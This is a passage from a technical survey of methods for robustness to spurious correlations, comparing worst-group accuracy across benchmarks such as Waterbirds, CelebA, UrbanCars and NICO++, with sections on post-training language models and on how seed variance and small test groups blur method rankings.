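LLR can still repair such networks. On CelebA, ERM with class weights had a very poor WGA, but refitting its last layer on class-balanced data raised it to match the best class-balanced ERM model. Three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation. Group balance is thus the main cause of LLR's gains, but perhaps not the only one.

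Perfectly balanced groups do not always give the best WGA. On MultiNLI, WGA fell as the group ratio approached 1, and Hill and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the best mix for this dataset has more majority than minority examples. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) tested four last-layer methods, including DFR and AFR, with an unequal mix of groups in the held-out set. All four kept or improved their WGA on Waterbirds and CelebA with the same total number of examples. This matters because minority examples are often the hardest to collect.

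### Two shortcuts instead of one

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, the background. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, argued that real images usually contain several shortcuts, and that suppressing one can make a model rely more on another. To test this, they built UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each is correlated with the type of car independently of the other.

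The two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups. Both cues match the car in 90.25% of the training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. According to the supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), each type of car has 4,000 training images, so only about ten images of each type have two misleading cues. The equal class sizes remove a complication of Waterbirds, where landbirds far outnumber waterbirds.

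WGA mostly reflects the groups in which both cues mislead, so it can hide a trade-off between the two shortcuts. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how much accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is unusual, and when both are.

A natural example occurs in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. It also raised accuracy on the carton class by 40 points, because the network used the watermark to identify cartons. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, a common way to reduce reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. By that measure it relied more on the watermark, but its overall accuracy fell by less (17.3 points against 26.7). Whether the watermark problem got worse therefore depends on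 the measure.

### Why fixing one shortcut can hurt a group

Alavi later derived when this happens, using a linear model in which each clue is independent of the others once the label is known. By Bayes' rule, a clue that agrees with the label with probability p shifts the log-odds by

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

toward the label it indicates. Alavi calls s the salience of the clue. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns to add up these shifts. For an image whose core feature is correct, the margin in favor of the right label is

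$$M = s_{\text{core}} \pm s_{\text{background}} \pm s_{\text{object}}$$

with a plus sign for each shortcut that agrees with the label and a minus sign for each one that conflicts with it. The model is right exactly when M is positive.

Suppose researchers now replace the background of every training image with a random one. The background then agrees with the label half the time, so its salience is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and it adds nothing to the sum. Alavi calls such a shortcut "covered".

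In an invented example, the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 80%. Their saliences, in the same order, are ln 9 ≈ 2.2, ln 19 ≈ 2.9 and ln 4 ≈ 1.4. The table gives the margin for each kind of image.

| Misleading shortcuts | None covered | Object covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
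| Background only | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Object only | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Both | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

At first the model fails only when both shortcuts mislead. When only the background misleads, the core feature and the object together outweigh it, by 2.2 + 1.4 to 2.9. Covering the object removes its contribution, and the model now gets these images wrong. In general, covering a shortcut that agrees with the label makes the model misclassify a group if the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience. Here the margin was 0.6 and the object's salience was 1.4.

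Covering another shortcut does not lower WGA, because the worst group is always the one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads. That group's margin is the core salience minus the saliences of all uncovered shortcuts, so covering one more can only raise it. In the example, covering the object raises the worst margin from −2.1 to −0.7, but no prediction becomes right and WGA stays at zero. Covering the background alone fixes every group, since the core feature is more salient than the object.

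The same rule holds for a max-margin classifier on noiseless data, with salience defined by each feature's size instead of its reliability. The logistic version assumes that every training example is edited, because unedited examples leave some weight on a covered shortcut. In simulations where every example was edited, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred, compared with 35% when Alavi edited only half of the examples.

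Deep networks mostly followed the rule too. Alavi added a watermark to a rebuilt version of Waterbirds and averaged results over five seeds. The background matched the bird 95% of the time, and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark did not match the bird. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background did not match. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, to 85.8% with the watermark covered, and to 98.2% with both covered.

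In a harder test with cats, dogs and four artificial shortcuts, 97.6% of the significant changes in group accuracy had the predicted sign. However, groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered lost 8.5 points of accuracy on average, although they were predicted to lose none. Alavi attributes this loss to images whose core feature was too weak to identify the animal, which the model had previously classified correctly using the remaining shortcuts.

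### What two shortcuts do to the ranking

Alavi turned the theory into a training method called PEEL. It tries edits, such as replacing the background, and keeps those that change the model's output more than harmless edits do. It then checks a sample for edits that altered the object and retrains the model on edited images. The next table gives the UrbanCars results, averaged over three seeds. The middle three columns are calculated from the published gaps.

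| Method | Training mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 37.1 | 20.0 |
| JTT | 92.2 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 71.2 |
| GroupDRO | 95.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| DFR | 94.2 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 86.9 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| PEEL, hand-made list of edits | 97.3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 97.8 | 94.1 |
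| PEEL, generated edits | – | – | – | – | 72.0 |

(WGA is lower than the figure for images with two misleading cues because that figure averages the two types of car.)

JTT raises worst-group accuracy by 51 points but lowers accuracy by 12.6 points on images where only the object is misleading. Such images are 19 times as common in the training mix as those with two misleading cues. JTT also shrinks the accuracy gap between the training mix and images with an unusual background from 8.3 points to 1.2, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the training mix. Accuracy on images with an unusual background rises by less than a point. JTT's gaps also vary by several points between seeds.

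PEEL has the best scores in every group of images with a misleading cue, but with the hand-made list it has far more information than the other methods. The list contains the exact background and object swaps, which Alavi could make perfectly because UrbanCars images consist of separate layers. The other methods had no such edits, and Alavi did not tune hyperparameters for any of them. A version of PEEL that used the model's mistakes to choose among the benchmark's known edits also reached 94.1%. This is evidence that PEEL can choose the right edits from a short list, but it does not test whether PEEL can create them.

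When image-generation software made the edits, WGA on UrbanCars dropped to 72.0% (range 64.8% to 76.8% across three runs), about level with JTT and well below DFR. On Waterbirds, WGA with generated edits was 80.0%, compared with 74.1% for ERM and 92.2% for DFR. On CelebA, it was slightly below ERM's. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background, whereas a random swap would change it about half the time.

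GroupDRO's 80.5% also helps explain its 20.0% on UrbanCars in VB-Mitigator, for which the second shortcut was one possible reason. Alavi used the same weak weight decay but stopped training at the epoch with the best validation WGA. The large difference suggests that a second shortcut alone does not make GroupDRO fail, and that the stopping rule matters a great deal.

UrbanCars and Waterbirds both have validation sets balanced across all groups, which favors last-layer methods. ShortcutProbe, which refits the last layer on validation data without group labels, may benefit from this balance. It gained nothing over ERM on Spawrious, which has no official validation set, so Alavi held out part of the training data. But it gained 37.6 points on CelebA, where the validation data are uneven, so balance cannot fully explain its gains.

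Adding shortcuts can also leave group-based methods with no examples of some groups. In the cats-and-dogs test, each of the four shortcuts matched the label 95% of the time, so among 8,000 training images, the expected number in which none of the four matches is 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05. GroupDRO reached 34.4% worst-group accuracy and DFR 43.6%, while PEEL with exact edits reached 71.3%. Refitting only the last layer with PEEL's edits gave 19.0%, because the network was trained from scratch on these images and had not learned to tell cats from dogs well. On the rebuilt Waterbirds, where the network was pretrained on ImageNet, refitting only the last layer reached 95.7%, close to the full method's 98.2%.

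### Strength, speed and layout of the spurious link

Debiasing methods have little to correct when the spurious correlation is weak. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied how often a spurious attribute accompanied the positive class in training, then tested on data where it did so only 5% of the time. On handwritten digits, no method improved substantially on the baseline until the training rate exceeded 85%. At 95%, most methods gained about 5 to 10 points of AUC, and at 98% the differences between methods widened. The results on CheXpert were less regular. A benchmark with a moderate correlation may therefore fail to separate good methods from poor ones.

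Methods that infer the groups also depend on how quickly a network learns the spurious feature. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces two versions of the SpuCoSun dataset, each with four classes and 16 groups. Networks learn the spurious feature before the core feature in both versions, but earlier in one than in the other. For each method, the team tried 16 settings, reran the best three with three seeds each and reported the best average.

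| Method | WGA, feature learned early | WGA, feature learned later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9 | 29.3 | +7.4 |
| JTT | 63.5 | 55.8 | −7.7 |
| SPARE | 66.3 | 62.2 | −4.1 |
| EIIL | 64.4 | 65.9 | +1.5 |
| DFR | 68.2 | 67.3 | −0.9 |
| Group balancing | 64.4 | 69.9 | +5.5 |

JTT and SPARE, which look for minority examples early in training, do worse when the spurious feature takes longer to learn. This fits the theory that JTT depends on its first model learning the shortcut before anything else. Joshi and colleagues conclude that slow features are harder for methods that infer groups, but EIIL, which also infers groups, does not follow the pattern. The same change moves group balancing, which uses the true group labels, from 3.8 points behind DFR to 2.6 points ahead.

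In Alavi's experiments, GroupDRO beats DFR by 80.1% to 71.9% on a version of Spawrious where each class appears mainly in one location, but DFR beats GroupDRO by 44.1% to 40.2% on a version where each class appears equally often in two locations. The ranking by average accuracy also reverses, so the change is unlikely to be an accident of one small group. But this comparison uses only three seeds and one dataset, so it is weak evidence that the layout of the correlation would have the same effect elsewhere.

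### Number of groups and size of the minority

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built *Stylized Meta-Album*, a much larger collection of images in which the spurious attribute is visual style. They used software to redraw photographs of plants, animals, textures and other subjects in 20 styles, such as clouds or Chinese painting. For each experiment they chose K classes and K styles, which gives K² groups. Each class kept all its images in one dominant style and only a fraction μ of its images in each other style.

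They compared, on eight datasets, the seven methods that Idrissi and colleagues had tested. The methods were ERM, JTT, GroupDRO, SUBG, RWG, SUBY and RWY, the last two of which balance classes instead of groups. Each method had 15 tuning runs and five repeats with the best settings, and used group labels for validation. They varied K from 2 to 12 with μ fixed at 0.1, and μ from 0.05 to 0.2 with K fixed at 2. They did not test every combination, so the results cannot show how the two properties interact.

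When μ was small, methods that used group labels in training generally did better, and SUBG sometimes led the others by a wide margin. As μ increased, the ranking changed as well as the size of the gaps, and at μ = 0.2 the methods performed about equally. SUBG's strength at μ = 0.05 is a little surprising, since it discards about 90% of the training images at that setting. Mussard and colleagues suggest that fixed balancing avoids a weakness of GroupDRO, which can put too much weight on small or noisy groups.

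At K = 12, none of the methods that train without group labels significantly beat ERM on any of the eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that greater diversity reduces bias by itself, because the model sees each class in more styles. But increasing K also weakens the spurious correlation. If all groups start at the same size, the share of a class that has its dominant style is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\mu}$$

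| K | Groups | Share in dominant style (μ = 0.1) | Relative size of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 91% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 77% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 64 | 59% | 6.2 |
| 12 | 144 | 48% | 11.5 |

A model that relied entirely on style would correctly classify 91% of the training images at K = 2 but fewer than half at K = 12. The training set also grows more than elevenfold. ERM may catch up because style predicts the label less well, because there are more data, or because there are more groups. Separating these causes would require lowering μ as K rises, so that the dominant share stays constant.

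On difficult datasets, WGA was also close to zero for most methods at high K, which makes them look alike even if they differ in other ways. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that all methods struggled with more groups, but they did so by comparing different datasets. Both results fit the interpretation that methods differ less when there are many groups, but none of them performs well.

The rule for choosing settings also mattered more at high K. For SUBG on the texture dataset, once K reached 4, choosing settings by the average of the three worst groups gave a higher final WGA than choosing by the single worst group. Mussard and colleagues did not test last-layer retraining, so their experiments don't show whether SUBG would also beat DFR when the minority is small.

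### Post-training of language models

The same question arises when developers train language models to give better answers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to reproduce good responses.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.
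- **Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)** learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

The team created nine small training sets for document questions, school arithmetic and instructions with constraints. Each set had two versions, with a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples. In one set, correct answers contained an irrelevant date. The team trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with one run per combination, for a total of 3 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 162 trained models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first with 10% spurious examples and then with 90%.

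| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: certain words in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: dates in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answers only late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: correct response is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
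| Arithmetic: certain words in correct answers | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Instructions: tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Instructions: word limit with a fixed last word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Instructions: banned word with a fixed last word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

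SFT leads on document questions in seven of the eight comparisons, and the preference methods lead on arithmetic in all four. The gap already exists at 10% on all six tasks, and it changes little at 90% on three of them. Resistance to spurious patterns therefore probably explains only part of the ranking. The training settings are another likely cause. SFT ran for three passes through the data, with a learning rate almost seven times DPO's, while DPO and KTO ran for one pass. These Llama models had already been trained to follow instructions, and lighter training may have preserved more of their skill at arithmetic. Scores for the models before this training would help test that explanation, but the results table does not include them.

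The spurious pattern itself has its clearest effect on document questions where the correct response is always "no answer". SFT leads DPO by 15.6 points when 10% of the examples have the pattern and trails it by 17.6 points when 90% do. All three models collapsed under SFT, so the result does not depend on one unlucky run. SFT trains a model to copy the responses in its training data, so a model trained mostly on refusals learns to refuse. SFT's lead over DPO also shrinks, from 13.4 points to 1.9, when answers come only from late in the passage. On arithmetic with answers only from 1 to 5, DPO's lead instead narrows from 24.9 points to 13.6, mainly because SFT improves.

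The instruction tasks provide little evidence about the ranking, because almost every model scores close to zero on two of the three and the differences on the third are small. The study also covers only synthetic patterns and one family of models from 2024, so it cannot establish which method is best for current models.

### Which data favor which methods

The table below shows which methods each property of the data favors. "Firm" means the effect appeared on several datasets in an experiment that isolated the property. "Moderate" means the evidence is consistent but has an important gap. "Tentative" means the evidence comes from one dataset or that something besides the property also changed.

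| Property of the data | What it favors | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set better balanced than the training set | LLR over ERM | Firm, though MultiNLI does best with some imbalance |
| Held-out set no better balanced than the training set | ERM at least equal to plain LLR | Firm |
| Few groups, with minorities about 5% the size of majorities | Methods that use group labels in training, especially SUBG | Moderate: eight datasets, but no last-layer methods |
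| Two shortcuts for which exact edits exist | PEEL over DFR, GroupDRO and JTT | Moderate: two datasets, but untuned rivals and extra information for PEEL |
| Core feature missing from the network's learned features | Retraining the whole network over refitting its last layer | Moderate: a large effect, but the datasets and networks differed |
| Spurious feature that networks learn later | Group balancing over JTT and SPARE | Tentative: one dataset |
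| Weak spurious correlation | No method clearly over the baseline | Tentative: clear on digits, irregular on X-rays |
| Many classes and many styles | ERM about equal to other methods without group labels in training | Tentative: the correlation also weakened and the data grew |
| Each class mainly in one location | GroupDRO over DFR | Tentative: one dataset, three seeds |
| Each class split evenly between two locations | DFR over GroupDRO | Tentative: one dataset, three seeds |
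| Training answers to document questions that are nearly all "no answer" | DPO over SFT | Tentative: one task, unequal training settings |

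## How seed variance and small groups blur the ranking

Several of these entries are tentative because they depend on three runs with one dataset. More runs would help, but they would remove only one of the four kinds of error in a published WGA:

- **Training seed.** Random numbers set the order of the data and some of the starting weights, so each run produces a different model.
- **Finite test group.** A test set contains only a sample of, say, blond men, and another sample would give another score.
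- **Finite validation group.** The validation scores that guide the choice of settings have the same sampling error, so researchers may pick the wrong model.
- **Best of many.** The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, because good luck helped it come first.

### Five runs per method

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues measured how much the seed affects results. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each of seven methods on each of four datasets and trained every combination five times, for a total of 7,000 runs. They used validation WGA to choose the settings and stopping point. The table gives test WGA with the standard deviation over five runs. RWY and SUBY are the class-balancing versions of RWG and SUBG.

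| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (coarse) | MultiNLI | Mean | Change in mean without validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 73.5 | −15.6 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 74.1 | −19.7 |
| RWY | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 76.2 | −13.1 |
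| SUBY | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 69.6 | −24.4 |
| RWG | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 | −17.2 |
| SUBG | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.8 | −10.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 80.5 | −14.9 |

JTT's result on CelebA is the noisiest. With five runs and a standard deviation of 7.7 points, the 95% interval for its mean is about 66% to 85%. That range includes the mean of every other method that trains without group labels. It also includes the 81.1% from JTT's original paper, so the difference between the two papers' results for JTT may be due to seed variance.

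Idrissi and colleagues applied the Alexander-Govern test, which compares several means without assuming that every method varies equally from run to run. They tested methods that use group labels in training separately from those that don't. Across the four datasets, only two methods differed significantly from the others in their test at the 5% level. GroupDRO did better on MultiNLI, and SUBY did worse on CivilComments.

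They think GroupDRO's result comes from negation words being rare in MultiNLI, which makes the spurious link mild. Full balancing would then do more harm by discarding data than good, while GroupDRO can correct the link more gently. They suspect that SUBY sometimes discards too much of a small group because it ignores groups when choosing which examples to drop.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between their means must be about 4.5 points to reach significance in a t-test with three runs each, 2.9 points with five and 1.9 with ten. Many leads in published tables are smaller than that.

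The last column shows how many points each method loses when models are chosen by average validation accuracy, the usual fallback when validation data have no group labels. For six of the seven methods, this loss exceeds the 10.9-point gap between the best and worst means. The order also changes, with SUBG (68.4%) overtaking GroupDRO (65.6%) and JTT (54.4%) dropping below ERM (57.9%).

### Studies with more seeds

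Some methods vary far less than JTT. *ProME* (2026) ran its method with ten seeds and found standard deviations of 0.62 points on Waterbirds and 0.51 on CelebA. The ten-seed means were within 0.62 points of the three-seed results. Three seeds are enough for a method that stable, but JTT's standard deviation on CelebA was 15 times as large as ProME's.

*GRIT* (2025) also used ten seeds. It takes the difference between two methods within each seed and reports a 95% interval for the average difference, which a ranking needs. In one setting, its method scored 1.3 points of WGA higher on average than a rival called PC, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 3.0, so ten seeds were not enough to establish which was better. The lead over ERM was 47.2 points, with an interval from 42.6 to 51.9. The paper states that these intervals cover only variation in training, because every run used the same test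 examples.

A seed that does better on one test set may not do better on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work by Jordan (2023) in which the correlation between seeds' performance on two test sets was only 3.1%, so most of the spread between seeds came from which test images each model happened to get right. The 2026 paper found correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% for its own measure, the share of inputs on which a model is provably stable under small changes. Some seeds can therefore be better than others, depending on the measure and the data. None of these studies ran the same check for WGA.

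### How precisely a test group measures accuracy

CelebA's test set has 19,962 images, and only 180 of them show blond men. Several published scores confirm this count because they correspond to whole numbers of men out of 180. ERM's 41.1% in the original GroupDRO paper is 74 of 180, and JTT's 81.1% is 146 of 180.

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n members of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

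$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{180}} \approx 0.024$$

for a model that is right about 88% of blond men. That is 2.4 points, and the 95% interval is about ±4.7 points. The next table makes the same calculation, again for a true accuracy of 88%, for the smallest group in five datasets.

| Dataset | Smallest validation group | 95% margin | Smallest test group | 95% margin |
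|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 613 | ±2.6 | 886 | ±2.1 |
| Waterbirds | 133 | ±5.5 | 642 | ±2.5 |
| CelebA | 182 | ±4.7 | 180 | ±4.7 |
| MetaShift | 33 | ±11.1 | 65 | ±7.9 |
| NICO++ | 25 or fewer | ±12.7 or more | 50 or fewer | ±9.0 or more |

Running more seeds does not shrink these margins of error, because every run is evaluated on the same 180 photographs of men. ProME's standard deviation on CelebA is 0.51 points, less than the 0.56 points that one photograph is worth, but the uncertainty from the choice of photographs is nearly five times that standard deviation. In SubpopBench's all-label results, DFR leads ReWeight on CelebA by 0.7 points, which is little more than one photograph.

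Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise than these margins suggest. A blurred or mislabeled photograph tends to defeat both methods, and such shared errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Only the images on which the methods disagree affect the difference. If A alone is right on b images and B alone is right on c, then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

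Suppose method A classifies 158 of the 180 men correctly and method B classifies 148, a lead of 5.6 points for A. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error is ±7.4 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But if the methods disagree on only 14 men, and A is right on 12 of them, the margin shrinks to ±4.0 points and the lead is significant.

This comparison requires each model's prediction for each image, which papers rarely include. It also works only within a single group. If A does worst on blond men and B does worst on women who are not blond, their WGAs come from different images, so the shared errors no longer cancel.

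### Why the lowest score is too low

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of several noisy scores, so it tends to fall below the true minimum. The effect is modest with four groups. If a model were right 88% of the time in each of four groups of 180 examples, its lowest measured accuracy would average about 85.5%.

With 360 groups the effect is large. Suppose that each has 49 test images and that the model's true accuracy is 75% in every one. The number of correct answers in a group then has a mean of 36.75 and a standard deviation of

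$$\sqrt{49 \times 0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 3.0$$

The model gets 28 or fewer of 49 right in about 0.5% of groups, so this will probably happen at least once among 360 groups. The most likely lowest score is 28, or 57%, and the average lowest score is about 56%. A reader would see a "worst group" 18 points below the average even though the model's true accuracy is the same for every group.

NICO++ has 360 groups, and Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each. That should give 18,000 images, but the test set has 17,483, so some groups are smaller. A few appear to be much smaller, because accuracy on 50 images is always an even percentage, yet CRT scored 33.3% and ReWeight 25.0% in the label-free results, both with no variation over three seeds. A group of 12 images, where each image changes accuracy by 8.3 points, could produce both scores, as could separate groups of three and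 four.

Most of the other label-free scores look like averages of a few such fractions. The runs in this table are reconstructed because SubpopBench's results table gives only averages and margins.

| Method | Published WGA on NICO++ | Three runs that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| BSoftmax (a loss adjusted for class size) | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 33.3, 33.3, 40.0 |
| ERM | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 25.0, 40.0, 40.0 |
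| CRT | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| SqrtReWeight | 32.8 ± 3.5 | 25.0, 33.3, 40.0 |
| JTT | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 25.0, 33.3, 33.3 |
| ReWeight | 25.0 ± 0.0 | 25.0, 25.0, 25.0 |

GroupDRO's 37.8% with all labels fits the same pattern, as the average of 33.3, 40.0 and 40.0.

The reconstruction also suggests that SubpopBench's margins are mislabeled. Yang and colleagues call them standard deviations, but the ones in the table match standard errors, which are smaller by a factor of √3. The usual standard deviation of 25, 40 and 40 is 8.7 points, more than twice the published 4.1. If the same formula was used for the other datasets, their runs also vary about twice as much as the margins suggest. DFR's lead over CRT on Waterbirds would easily hold up after that correction, but its lead over ERM on NICO++, already uncertain, would not.

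### How much of the NICO++ disagreement is noise?

One way to test whether the methods differ is to compare the spread of their scores with the spread that seeds alone would cause. SubpopBench has 16 distinct methods without group labels. On NICO++, the variance of their mean scores is 9.8. If the margins are standard errors, seed noise alone would produce a variance of about 10.8, so the scores give no evidence that the methods differ. On Waterbirds, the variance is 21.9, and seed noise alone would produce 3.6 under the same assumption.

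Reliability is the share of the variance that is not noise. It is about 0.84 on Waterbirds (0.43 without DFR) and roughly zero on NICO++. These are rough estimates from three runs per method. If the published margins were standard deviations, the NICO++ estimate would rise to about 0.6 or 0.75, depending on how the deviations were calculated.

Noise of this kind makes benchmarks appear to disagree. Bell and colleagues measure agreement between two benchmarks by the correlation between the methods' WGAs. If the two have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, and their errors are independent, then

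$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.25, two benchmarks whose true rankings of the methods agreed perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.46, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by this square root is a standard correction, which Spearman proposed in 1904, but it fails when reliability is close to zero. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied it to two measures of how difficult training images are, and the formula returned impossible correlations because some of the estimated reliabilities were near or below zero.

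The order of most methods on NICO++ is therefore probably noise, but DFR's poor result with all group labels probably is not. In the earlier comparison, DFR's WGA was almost 14 points below the next-lowest method's. Its average accuracy also fell by about seven points, while the sampling error of that average, which covers 17,483 images, is only about 0.3 points. The contrast Bell and colleagues drew with Waterbirds seems to reflect a real weakness in DFR, even though its exact rank means little.

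### The luck of choosing among many settings

Choosing the configuration with the highest validation score favors lucky scores. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so if 50 configurations all had a true accuracy of 88% on this group, each score would have a standard error of 2.4 points. The highest of 50 independent scores would be about 5.4 points too high on average, or about 4.3 points with 16 configurations, the number in SubpopBench. The real excess is smaller because the configurations misclassify many of the same men.

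A separate test set removes this inflation from the final score, although the choice of settings remains partly random. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for SubpopBench's all-label results on the test set, so those scores can still be inflated. Methods whose scores vary more across settings benefit more from this.

The number of configurations tried matters more for some methods than for others. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, the five best configurations of RWY on CivilComments ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%. For the three methods that used group labels in training, each method's five best configurations were within 2.7 points of each other on every dataset. A smaller search would probably have lowered those methods' scores only slightly, but it could have moved RWY from near the top of its class to the bottom.

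### When validation has two minority examples

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested methods when minority data was almost absent. It used five image datasets, four of them in two versions. In the symmetric version, a spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, which left one small group in each class. In the asymmetric version, only one class had a small group. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a minority group had eight images for training and two for validation. The test sets were much larger. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions.

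For each version they trained one biased ResNet-18 from random weights, then tried to correct it with five methods. DFR and GroupDRO are familiar. The other three came from research on explaining a network's decisions:

- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's features that encodes the spurious attribute and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
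- **CFKD** edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then identifies the edits that left the true class unchanged, and the network trains on those images with their correct labels.

The table gives test WGA when the methods that need group labels had the correct ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
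| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| CelebA smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| CelebA smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| CelebA blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| CelebA blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
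| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |

(Squares has a small square whose brightness sets the class and a background whose brightness is spurious. The smiling task has a watermark as the spurious feature, and Camelyon17 has tissue images from two hospitals.)

CFKD has the best mean, but it comes last on asymmetric Camelyon17, below the uncorrected network. It also had an advantage over the other methods because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender kept the data equal for all methods, which put DFR at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, usually eight per group. The network already classified most of these images perfectly, so there was little error to correct. DFR came first on Follicles, where it had 93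 images per group.

Every method except CFKD chose a model by its average group accuracy in validation. When a group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model that is right 40% of the time on a minority group has a 16% chance of getting both images right, while one that is right 80% of the time has a 36% chance of missing at least one.

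Validation scores were unreliable for model selection on two tasks. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond task, validation scores were best when the correction was applied at layer 1 of the network, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. For RR-ClArC on the symmetric smiling task, with group labels inferred by software, the 20 models with the best validation scores differed widely on the test set, and their validation scores did not predict which would do well. Validation scores were still useful for selection on the simpler Squares data.

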